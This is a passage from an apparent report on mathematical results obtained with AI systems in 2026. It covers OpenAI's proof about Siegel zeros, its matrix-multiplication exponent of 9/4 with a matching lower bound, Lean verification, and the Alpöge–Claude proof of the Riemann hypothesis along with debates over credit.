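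Digesting these results thus mostly took weeks, and AI systems did a large part of the work. The 199-page paper is taking longer. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited mathematicians to help rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts, which they say are sometimes hard to understand and have incomplete citations. Tao proposed comparing the different proofs by having an AI system work out the largest d that each one leaves possible for Gauss's question. The calculation is tedious for people, but comparing the results would show which arrangement of the argument is strongest. If one of these values is small enough, a computer could check the remaining cases and solve Gauss's problem again.

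### How deep a three-page proof can be

Most of the ingredients in Barreto's three pages would have been familiar to a number theorist in 1970. Banks calls the determinant a type of argument familiar from transcendence theory, the study of numbers such as π that satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Guo describes the underlying mechanisms as established.

But a proof's length measures how hard it is to check and is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Erdős's coin-tossing argument for R(k) takes a few lines and started a whole method. Andrew Sutherland's explanation for the cycle double cover conjecture, that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away, doesn't apply here, because Granville and others spent decades trying to exclude Siegel zeros. Granville told Quanta Magazine that this proof moved him more, in a way, than the one for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis,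 since he had worked on this problem. Barreto also reached the final three-page version by starting from a finished proof that other people and models had already simplified.

Gowers's test, finding the shortest list of hints from which an expert could rebuild the proof, is more useful here. One hint might be nearly enough: a Siegel zero makes the same congruence hold for almost all primes, so the expert should look for a single whole number that all those primes must divide. This is a guess, since nobody can now test it on an expert who has not heard of the proof. If it is right, the idea was small but lay outside the analytic methods that specialists such as Zhang were using.

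By this report's definitions, the proof about Siegel zeros extends known methods, but it fits that category less clearly than the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis does. The quasi-Riemann proof combined tools that specialists already used for related questions about Gauss sums, while the proof about Siegel zeros applied a technique from a different part of number theory to a question about L-functions. Within about a month, at least five people had reworked the Siegel zeros proof, and their versions changed nearly every component except the central one, the use of sign-reversing primes to force divisibility. If that step proves useful for other questions about zeros, mathematicians may come to regard it as a technique in its own right.

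## The exponent of matrix multiplication

For matrix multiplication, unlike most of the problems so far, experts had theorems and not just opinions about whether known methods would be enough. From 2015 on, complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem needs, proved numerical limits on what the standard methods could achieve. These limits show exactly which methods OpenAI's model had to abandon to lower the exponent to 9/4 in autumn 2026. In November the model also proved that no method can lower it further.

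### Seven multiplications instead of eight

To multiply two 2×2 matrices by the school method, one forms eight products of entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e&f\\g&h\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} ae+bg & af+bh\\ ce+dg & cf+dh\end{pmatrix}.$$

Strassen's method from 1969 needs only these seven:

$$\begin{aligned} &m_1=(a+d)(e+h),\quad m_2=(c+d)e,\quad m_3=a(f-h),\quad m_4=d(g-e),\\ &m_5=(a+b)h,\quad m_6=(c-a)(e+f),\quad m_7=(b-d)(g+h). \end{aligned}$$

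The top right entry is $m_3+m_5$, because the two copies of $ah$ cancel. The other entries are $m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7$, $m_2+m_4$ and $m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6$. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Strassen was trying to prove that eight products were necessary, and eventually realized he couldn't because seven are enough.

Applying these formulas recursively to blocks, as with the 48-term scheme for 4×4 matrices, takes about $n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.807}$ multiplications instead of $n^3$. The extra additions don't change the exponent, because each time the matrix size doubles, the number of additions at each step only quadruples, while the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7.

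The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. The product has n² entries, so ω is at least 2. Most experts thought it was exactly 2, according to IFLScience. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful".

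### The laser method and the fall to 2.37

In matrix multiplication, as in many other problems, every output is a sum of products, and each product multiplies a number from the first input by a number from the second. Complexity theorists describe such a problem by its table of coefficients, called a tensor. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of multiplications that solves the problem. An algorithm for multiplying matrices can start from another tensor that takes few multiplications to compute and convert it into matrix multiplications.

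In 1981 Arnold Schönhage showed how to profit from computing several matrix products together. If p independent products of m×m matrices take r multiplications in total, then

$$p\,m^{\omega} \le r.$$

Strassen's formula is the case p = 1, m = 2, r = 7. Schönhage's inequality lowered the known bound on the exponent to about 2.52, and in 1986 Strassen reached 2.48 with his laser method. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams explain in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* that the method needs a tensor that can be computed with few multiplications and a proof that it yields a lot of matrix multiplication. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found the tensor that everyone used afterwards. It consists of small matrix products that share some of their inputs and outputs. A high power of it contains a huge number of larger products, and setting suitable inputs to zero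 leaves many that share no inputs or outputs, so Schönhage's inequality applies.

This gave an exponent of 2.376 in 1987. Over almost forty years, people analysed higher and higher powers of the same tensor and lowered the exponent by less than 0.005. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives 2.371177 as the last record of this kind before OpenAI's. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) still uses the older framework and describes a construction with 212,820 coordinates, which a computer had to tune.

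### Theorems about what a method cannot do

Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that analysing ever higher powers of Coppersmith and Winograd's tensor in the established way can never bring the exponent down to 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants can never bring it down to 2.3078. These limits depend on the choice of tensor within the Coppersmith–Winograd family. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* notes that for the smallest, even an exponent below 2.239 remained conceivable.

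"Limits on All Known (And Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication", a 2018 paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, then covered a wider class of methods. It proved that a large family of tensors like Coppersmith and Winograd's cannot bring the exponent below some fixed number above 2, as the blog post *Limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) recounts. In 2019 Alman proved that no way of converting a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor into matrix products can give an exponent of 2.168 or lower.

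The reason is that a conversion can lose something. Suppose that it takes R independent multiplications to make a tensor S, and that one can recover only Q independent multiplications from it, both measured per copy when there are many copies. If m copies of S are enough to multiply two n×n matrices, they are also enough for anything one can extract from a matrix product, and that includes about n² independent multiplications. So $Q^m$ is at least about n², and the cost is

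$$R^m = (Q^m)^{\log R/\log Q} \;\ge\; n^{\,2\log R/\log Q}.$$

If R = Q, the limit is 2, which is no obstacle. If R = 9 and Q = 8, no analysis of S can give a bound below 2.11.

These theorems limit what can be proved from particular starting points, and their exact conditions show how to get past the limits. In 2022 Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got below 2.3725, to 2.3719, by treating the inputs and the output differently in the analysis. Getting below the other limits would require a different tensor, with R and Q closer together.

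### OpenAI's algorithm

According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI made its first improvement, an exponent below 2.258, in late September. A manuscript dated 2 October gave 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) breaks the proof into a few ingredients.

The model started from polynomial multiplication. If two polynomials have a and b coefficients, their product has a + b − 1. One can evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiply the two values at each point, and work out the product's coefficients from the results. This takes a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab.

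Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications, and one can recover at least *a* independent multiplications from the product, so less than a factor of two is lost. The limit from the previous formula is therefore at most 2 log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*. This bound is 2.20 for *a* = 1,000 and 2.10 for *a* = 1,000,000, and it tends to 2 as *a* grows, so the older theorems do not rule out this starting point.

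It remains to get matrix products out of polynomials. The simplest ones come for free, since multiplying a polynomial by a single number is the same as multiplying a list by a number. The gain comes from a step that Amanov and colleagues call tripling, and a small case shows the whole trick. Take a polynomial with two coefficients and another with four, where ε stands for a tiny number:

$$(a_0 + a_1 z)\,(p + \varepsilon q_0 z + \varepsilon q_1 z^2 + r z^3).$$

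This takes 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 multiplications. The coefficients of the product, in order, are

$$a_0p,\quad a_1p+\varepsilon a_0q_0,\quad \varepsilon(a_0q_1+a_1q_0),\quad a_0r+\varepsilon a_1q_1,\quad a_1r.$$

Dividing the middle one by ε and letting ε tend to zero leaves $a_0p$, $a_1p$, $a_0r$, $a_1r$ and the sum $a_0q_1+a_1q_0$. Computing these five quantities would normally take six multiplications. The products with p and with r sit at the two ends and leave a gap, and the third calculation fits there because the terms that spill out of the gap vanish with ε. A standard argument from around 1980 then removes ε without changing the exponent.

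The method does the work of six multiplications with five. Repeating it with the roles of the two inputs and the output exchanged gives, over many copies, the product of 6×6 matrices with about 5³ = 125 multiplications instead of 216. The exponent is then 3 log 5/log 6, or about 2.695, which is already below Strassen's 2.807.

For longer polynomials the proof needs one more new step. It trades two multiplications by polynomials with b coefficients for one by a polynomial with b + 1 and one by a polynomial with b − 1. Repeating this spreads the lengths out until some polynomials are long enough to triple. After the best possible combination of these steps, matrices of size $a^8$ take about $(2a-1)^{18}$ multiplications, and so

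$$\omega \;\le\; \frac{18\,\log(2a-1)}{8\,\log a} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{18}{8} = \frac94 \quad\text{as } a\to\infty.$$

### What people made of the proof

OpenAI's proof covers only the complex numbers and does not construct an algorithm. It uses a theory of Strassen's from the 1980s to show that a suitable combination of the steps must exist. People removed both limitations within a month. Amanov and colleagues proved the bound in every number system in which one can divide, including arithmetic modulo a prime, and Maier credits Houxi Lü with extending the key step in the same direction. Following Przemysław Uznański, Amanov and colleagues also covered non-square matrices. One can multiply an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix in barely more operations than it takes to write down the n⁴ entries of the answer.

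Pass found an explicit identity of Strassen's kind, which applies to blocks again and again. It packs c + 2 polynomial products into c slightly longer ones, and for each c it reaches any exponent above

$$\frac32\cdot\frac{\log\bigl(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\bigr)}{\log\bigl(1+\frac2c\bigr)}.$$

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, lower than any bound from the laser method, and it tends to 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm is impractical because its constants are enormous. Shpilka (2026) published another explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) replaces Strassen's theory with an elementary case of Schönhage's inequality and a notion of value that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990.

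Most of the argument needs only old tools, but the tripling step and the trade between lengths were new. Amanov and colleagues trace the other ingredients to papers by Strassen and Schönhage, and write that OpenAI's proof uses "new ideas". The algorithm therefore comes closer to a conceptual breakthrough than the unit distance construction, which needed only identities already in print. The new idea fits into one line of algebra, and polynomial multiplication was already in specialists' textbooks.

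### Why these ingredients stop at 9/4

Amanov and colleagues also proved a limit on the new method. The idea is to assign every tensor a value such that no conversion turns a tensor into one with a higher value, values multiply when tensors are combined, and r independent multiplications have value r. Producing a tensor with value P then takes at least P multiplications.

They wrote down a list that is consistent with every conversion in OpenAI's proof and assigns $n^{9/4}$ to the product of two n×n matrices, so no combination of those conversions can give an exponent below 9/4. The older limits compare with this one as follows.

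| What the theorem covers | Exponent it cannot beat | 9/4 is |
|---|---|---|
| Higher powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, in the established analysis (2015) | 2.3725 | lower |
| A wide class of variants of that analysis (2015) | 2.3078 | lower |
| Every known way of converting a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor (2019) | 2.168 | higher |
| OpenAI's polynomial steps in any combination (2026) | 2.25 | equal |

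The 2015 theorems rule out an exponent of 9/4 for the methods they cover, but the model avoided this limit by changing the tensor. Alman's theorem left open the possibility of an exponent below 9/4, but that possibility turned out not to exist.

In October nobody knew that, and a conversion not used in OpenAI's proof might have violated the values that Amanov and colleagues assigned to tensors. They pointed out that ω would be exactly 9/4 if some assignment of values valid for every possible conversion agreed with theirs on the tensors in question.

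### The lower bound

Until then the best lower bounds, proved by Markus Bläser, were of the form 2.5n². A constant factor doesn't affect the exponent, so nobody could rule out ω = 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. He had been sceptical, but only because he saw no strong argument either way. He was shocked less by the value than by the fact that anyone could prove a bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

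On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript that proves ω = 9/4 in every such number system. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, explains that the proof and a companion manuscript use geometry to assign tensors values that no conversion can increase.

The matrix product is $c_{ik} = \sum_j a_{ij}b_{jk}$, so A and B share the index j, A and C share i, and B and C share k. Suppose the three matrices lie at three points of some space, and each index has a weight, on a logarithmic scale, equal to the distance between the two matrices that share it. An ordinary independent multiplication corresponds to an index that all three matrices share, which has its own weight. The exponent is at least the sum of the three distances divided by the weight of this common index.

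In ordinary flat space this gives nothing new. By the formula in Zhou's paper, the common index there always costs exactly half the sum of the distances, so the ratio is 2. The better choice is a tripod, three rods of length 1 joined at one end, with distances measured along the rods. The tips are 2 apart, so the distances add up to 6. The common index costs 8/3, and

$$\frac{6}{8/3} = \frac94.$$

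The long part of the proof shows that no algorithm can beat these figures. Maier outlines it as an argument by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm beat 9/4 by some fixed margin. One could then use it to repeatedly compress a network of small tensors that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A separate lower bound, which relies on companion papers released the same day, shows that the complexity of such networks can't be made arbitrarily low, even if they test many lists at once and share work between them. Enough rounds of compression would push the complexity below that bound.

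The manuscript also contains a lower bound for each matrix size. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. This exceeds 2.5n² only when n is larger than 625. For 4×4 matrices the bound is only 12, so it doesn't show whether the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's algorithm are the minimum.

An intermediate step, a bound on testing whether the words in a list are distinct, turned out to be a result in its own right because it grows faster than the length of the list. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, all earlier bounds of this kind for circuits made of logic gates had been proportional to the length, and two outside mathematicians noticed the new result in the manuscript. Zhou credits Weis with the circuit bound and recovers it by another route.

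Others are already using the geometry itself. Zhou's paper, also from November, treats matrix multiplication as the triangle, or k = 3 case, in a family of problems where every two of k tables share an index. If each index takes q values, the number of multiplications needed per copy, when many copies are computed together, grows like $q^{k^2/4}$, which is $q^{9/4}$ for the triangle. If the test of a conceptual breakthrough is whether later work uses the proof's tools, the lower bound has a stronger case than any other AI result covered so far in this report. Strassen introduced the general kind of price list, and the distances are new. Few people can have read all 111 pages yet, and someone may still find a precursor.

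### What Lean has checked

OpenAI formalised the statement that ω equals 9/4, which includes both the algorithm and the lower bound. Maier read the formal statement and found it short. It defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one, and requires the outputs to equal the matrix product exactly. It defines the exponent as the smallest achievable rate of growth in the number of operations. A tool called Comparator is meant to confirm that a Lean proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

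The manuscript allows division, but the formal version doesn't. This matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite number systems without changing the exponent. The formal theorem doesn't include the bound for each size, $n^{9/4}/2$.

### Prompting and human input

凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that an unreleased internal model produced most of the manuscripts in its collection while the company was testing it on open research problems. The average of three hours' computing per result is not very informative about this case. The exponent fell in two steps within days, from 2.258 to 9/4, and the lower bound relies on several companion papers. Both facts suggest that someone, or the model itself, returned to the problem using earlier results, as OpenAI's staff did when they put the Euler solution into the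 prompts for Navier–Stokes. This is an inference, and it is unclear how much staff chose or suggested.

The literature had also changed between the two results. In September, a system trying to prove a lower bound would have had no target value, and most experts believed there was nothing to prove. By late October the number 9/4 was public, and Amanov and colleagues had observed what kind of price list would prove it exact. If the model had access to their paper, it started with a much more precise question than anyone had before, somewhat as Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown Zhang which inequality to improve. It would still have had to find the tripod and prove that no algorithm can undercut its prices.

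## The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on the fluid equations, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It shows that every zero of the zeta function in the critical strip has real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October theorem had only ruled out real parts above 7/8. The new proof also covers all Dirichlet L-functions. It does not cover the larger families of L-functions that the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" sometimes includes, though Alpöge expects the method to extend further.

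### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive has 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive is seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which volunteers have built over years.

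A computer could check the proof, although nobody could read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities published the next day, expresses full confidence in the proof and gives four reasons.

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in number theory had vetted, so nobody had to trust a definition written for this proof.
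2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The steps are valid. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as set theory itself is sound.

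Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend, and that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

### The forecasts it overturned

Almost nobody expected a proof in 2026. The predicted date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Many forecasters on such sites don't keep their predictions up to date, so the real expectation was probably a little earlier than 2035.

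Experts' forecasts were also cautious. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Tao called the 7/8 theorem the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, but predicted only that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Claude made the worst forecast. When asked for the odds of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its main mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

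Some people have since become more optimistic. Bettors put the chance that someone settles P versus NP before 2028 at about 5% one week and above 50% the next. Mowshowitz considers this jump an overreaction.

### What multiplicity does in Stepanov's argument

Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation in two unknowns modulo a prime p. There are about p solutions, and the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is that the count differs from p by at most a constant times √p. André Weil proved this in the 1940s using difficult geometry, and Stepanov later found an elementary method.

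Stepanov's polynomial vanishes m times at every solution. The number m is the multiplicity. One can build such a polynomial with a degree of about mp + cp, where c is a constant that depends on the equation. Dividing the degree by m bounds the number of solutions, which is therefore at most about

$$\frac{mp+cp}{m} = p + \frac{cp}{m}.$$

Suppose p is about a million. With m = 1, the error term is c million, as large as the main term, so the bound is useless. With m = 1,000, the error is only 1,000c, which is the size of the error in Weil's bound. The construction fails if m is much larger than √p, but m only needs to be about √p to reach that size.

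A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity at least m wherever it and its first m − 1 derivatives vanish, so high multiplicity is easy to arrange. For whole numbers, divisibility by a prime corresponds to a zero, and divisibility by a high power of that prime corresponds to a repeated zero. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so there was no systematic way to force divisibility by high powers of primes.

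OpenAI's short proof about Siegel zeros works without such a device. Alpöge writes that he immediately recognised it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. Such an argument loses a constant factor, like the bound above with m = 1. This loss is tolerable in an argument against a Siegel zero, because such a zero would bias almost all the primes in a long range, but it is not tolerable in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

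### Theta lifts

The substitute for multiplicity is a long chain of theta lifts. A theta function adds up the values of a bell curve over all the points of a grid. The simplest uses the whole numbers as its grid:

$$\theta(t) = \sum_{n} e^{-\pi n^2 t}, \qquad \theta(1/t) = \sqrt t\;\theta(t).$$

For example, θ(4) is almost exactly 1 and θ(1/4) is almost exactly 2. Riemann used this symmetry in 1859 to show that the zeros of zeta lie symmetrically about the middle line.

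In higher dimensions one can change the grid in two independent ways, g and h, and the resulting sum θ(g, h) has a large set of symmetries in each of them. This makes it a converter. Given a function f with the right symmetries in g, one forms

$$F(h) = \int f(g)\,\theta(g,h)\,dg,$$

and F automatically has the symmetries that belong to h. F is the theta lift of f. The integral works like multiplying a list of numbers by a table to get another list, with θ as the table. Both functions are automorphic forms, functions with an unusually large group of symmetries, of which the modular forms in Wiles's proof are the simplest kind. One can then lift F in turn, to a function with yet another group of symmetries, and so on.

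In Alpöge's proof, each lift in the chain imitates one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. The number of lifts is a thousand when X is a million, and it grows without limit as X grows. Alpöge expected the length of the chain to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and added, "And yet, what else could it be?" Stepanov's calculation suggests a reason for the second remark. In that calculation, a multiplicity of √p produces an error of size √p, and the Riemann hypothesis requires an error of about √X.

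### From the chain to the zeros

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, splits the argument into one hard estimate and two standard deductions. The estimate concerns the sum

$$G(x) = \sum_{n \le x} \Lambda(n)\Bigl(\frac xn - 1\Bigr) - x\log x + (1+\gamma)\,x,$$

where Λ is the von Mangoldt function (log p at powers of a prime p, otherwise 0) and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The last two terms remove what the sum would be if the primes followed their average exactly. At x = 10 the three parts are 9.115, −23.026 and 15.772, which leaves 1.861. Under the Riemann hypothesis G(x) can never stray from log 2π, about 1.838, by more than 0.047√x.

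1. The proof combines sums like G for a family of L-functions, with positive weights. It shows that the combination is at most $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout ranges from Y to $Y^{3/2}$, with Y as large as one likes and ε as small as one likes. The theta lifts do their work here, together with Galois representations and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, which studies how arithmetic quantities grow in infinite towers of number fields.
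2. The wave that a zero with real part β contributes, of height about $x^\beta$, swings both up and down, which is roughly why a ceiling on one side is enough to exclude any β above 1/2. The positive weights ensure that one L-function's zeros can't hide another's.
3. By symmetry, if there are no zeros to the right of the middle line, there are none to its left.

The estimate is the only difficult part of the proof. Computer checks have confirmed the whole proof and, separately, the two deductions, which assume the estimate.

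### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge's note includes a timeline that runs from 6 October to 16 November, and it is the main evidence for the division of labour.

- 6 October: OpenAI releases the determinant proof about Siegel zeros.
- 9 October: a first source of repeated prime factors appears. On certain elliptic curves with extra symmetry, and for suitable primes p, differentiating p times in a row gives a multiple of p. Differentiating *a* times therefore gives about *a*/p factors of p.
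- From 19 October: Alpöge has a short new proof of Weil's theorem and of Pierre Deligne's generalisation of it, which relies only on the sign of one quantity. This is the toy setting.
- 20 October: he settles on the sum G(x) above.
- 16 November: the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge says he was guiding the work towards combining two quite different ideas from the toy setting, and that he chose the corresponding situation over the whole numbers. He doesn't name the ideas, but the timeline suggests they were Stepanov's method and the sign argument. He had also been looking for a determinant built from automorphic forms. When he and Claude found one that gave multiplicity 2 instead of 1, and saw that more theta lifts would raise it further, he knew they would succeed.

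From that point, he says, he was out of his element because he has little mastery of automorphic forms for larger symmetry groups. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that the chain of √X lifts was one of dozens of such moments.

Accounts of the proof already differ over who came up with the key step. Maier reads the note as crediting Claude with the idea of imitating multiplicity by a chain of theta lifts. Alpöge presents the chain as joint work, writing that the ideas in the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and credits Claude specifically with its unbounded length.

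This account comes from one employee of the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge warns that where Claude is the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". He gives Claude more credit than himself, and people rarely do that by mistake, but nobody has published the conversations.

### Claude's attempt in August

Anthropic has published a much fuller record of an earlier attempt, in August 2026, when Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge's plan. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed but had proved, as a by-product, that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line.

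Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, describes 54 hours of work by a coordinating copy of Claude and about 60 sub-agents. The person in the conversation mostly offered encouragement, such as "Let's do all rungs now", and a few starting points for ideas. Thirty of the sub-agents worked on the Riemann hypothesis itself without making progress. An earlier session with about a thousand agents had produced 106 candidate ideas, and the coordinator found that each was a known theorem, a restatement of the hypothesis, a finite numerical check or close to a tautology.

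Each attempt was tested against a control case, a function that resembles zeta but violates the hypothesis. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, for instance, has a symmetry like zeta's but no product over the primes, and some of its zeros lie off the critical line. Any argument for the hypothesis that also works for this function must be wrong. Every approach that passed such tests turned out to need a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis as its first real step. When the person took this convergence as a sign of momentum, the coordinator replied that "honing in on where the wall is ≠ finding a door".

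Claude had already tried several ingredients of the November proof in its failed attempts, but had not found how to use them. One sub-agent tried a tower of theta lifts, another tried methods from Iwasawa theory, and another tried the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures and theorems that links automorphic forms to Galois representations. In August, Claude tried to get a certain positivity from the theta tower and failed. Nothing in the record connects the tower with Stepanov's multiplicity.

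Alpöge's involvement is one of at least three differences between the two attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed. By November, Claude also had OpenAI's proof about Siegel zeros to build on, and Tao writes that Alpöge used an internal model, which may have been stronger.

### A human leap, a machine leap or a long combination

One reading is that Alpöge had the idea and Claude carried it out. By his own account, he chose Stepanov's method and the toy setting and decided to look for an automorphic determinant, and Claude's attempt without these in August failed. On this reading he gave Claude a target, as Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım gave Zhang one, but his was less definite. Theirs was an exact inequality, which they had proved would be enough. Alpöge had an analogy in an area he did not know well, and he could not have said in advance that the chain of steps would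 work.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers the opposite reading and suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professionals first took for a mistake. The √X chain is the best evidence that a machine made a conceptual leap. Stepanov's method would lead one to try a chain of length √X, but it is surprising that anyone could control one that long. Claude seems to have worked out how to do so, though few people can yet judge how original that work is.

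The third possibility is that the proof is a very long combination of known theory. Tao wrote on the day of the release that, on a very first look, it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers analysed the code and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, many of which are established theories that Mathlib lacked.

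That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how much of the existing theory people had already formalized in Lean. A formal proof of Cohen's theorem on the continuum hypothesis, written from scratch, would also consist mostly of ordinary set theory, even though forcing was a new method. The view that the proof combines known ideas depends on whether earlier papers already use theta lifts as a stand-in for multiplicity, and nobody has pointed to one that does. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof".

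By the definitions used here, most of the proof extends known methods and one step looks like a conceptual breakthrough. If that assessment holds up, Alpöge and Claude share the breakthrough, because Alpöge supplied the reason to look for a substitute for multiplicity and Claude found out how to get enough of it.

The number theorist Frank Calegari is less sure how to divide the credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written under the name Persiflage (2026), he says that Alpöge "discovered" the proof in something like the literal sense. He borrows Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, where Alpöge found the one with the proof. When a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the image wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and added, "The truth is I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement." He thinks Alpöge is perhaps the person best at getting theorems out of AI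 systems, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

### Shorter versions

In his note, Alpöge put the length of a prose version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the text has about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said he had deliberately let the length grow unchecked, and bet that most of the text would prove unnecessary.

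He was soon proved right about the code. Volunteers had tried deleting everything the final theorem never used, but this removed at most 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. By the next day Rubinstein had confirmed that six proof checkers accepted it.

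Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but the calculation uses the joke figure. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to use as few lines as possible, so it is probably denser than the original, and its true length in prose could be several times 310 pages. Even so, the compact edition seems too short to contain the general theory that the first readers saw in the original. The proof may need only special cases of that theory.

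Even a short proof in Lean needs explaining. On 1 December Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein is writing a guide that covers the argument only for the zeta function. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. By contrast, mathematicians digested OpenAI's proof about Siegel zeros within about a month.

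### What nobody can judge yet

Some critics think Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees, because the alternative was to throw the proof away. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defining a proof as something that people can share and that gives them understanding. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof. The dispute is partly about the word "proof", since they and the Lean community could agree that the hypothesis is true and that few people know why.

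Specialists in automorphic forms would have to judge whether the theta-lift step is new to the literature, and to do so they need a description of the step that they can compare with older papers. It would be a technique rather than a one-off if someone used it elsewhere, but two weeks is too short for that.

The theta lifts may also be unnecessary. Maynard proved bounded gaps between primes without Zhang's estimate, and Guo's proof about Siegel zeros did not need the second square root that gave OpenAI's argument its margin. Alpöge suspects that he made strange and suboptimal choices in the proof, and expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly. Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, has a separate 940-page manuscript on the hypothesis, which he says has many problems and is far from ready. If a short proof keeps the chain of lifts, the case for a new concept will be much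 stronger. If a short proof works without them, Claude's √X will have been one way to reach a proof, and the lasting idea may be the sign argument in Alpöge's toy setting.

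## How often AI systems succeed, and on which problems

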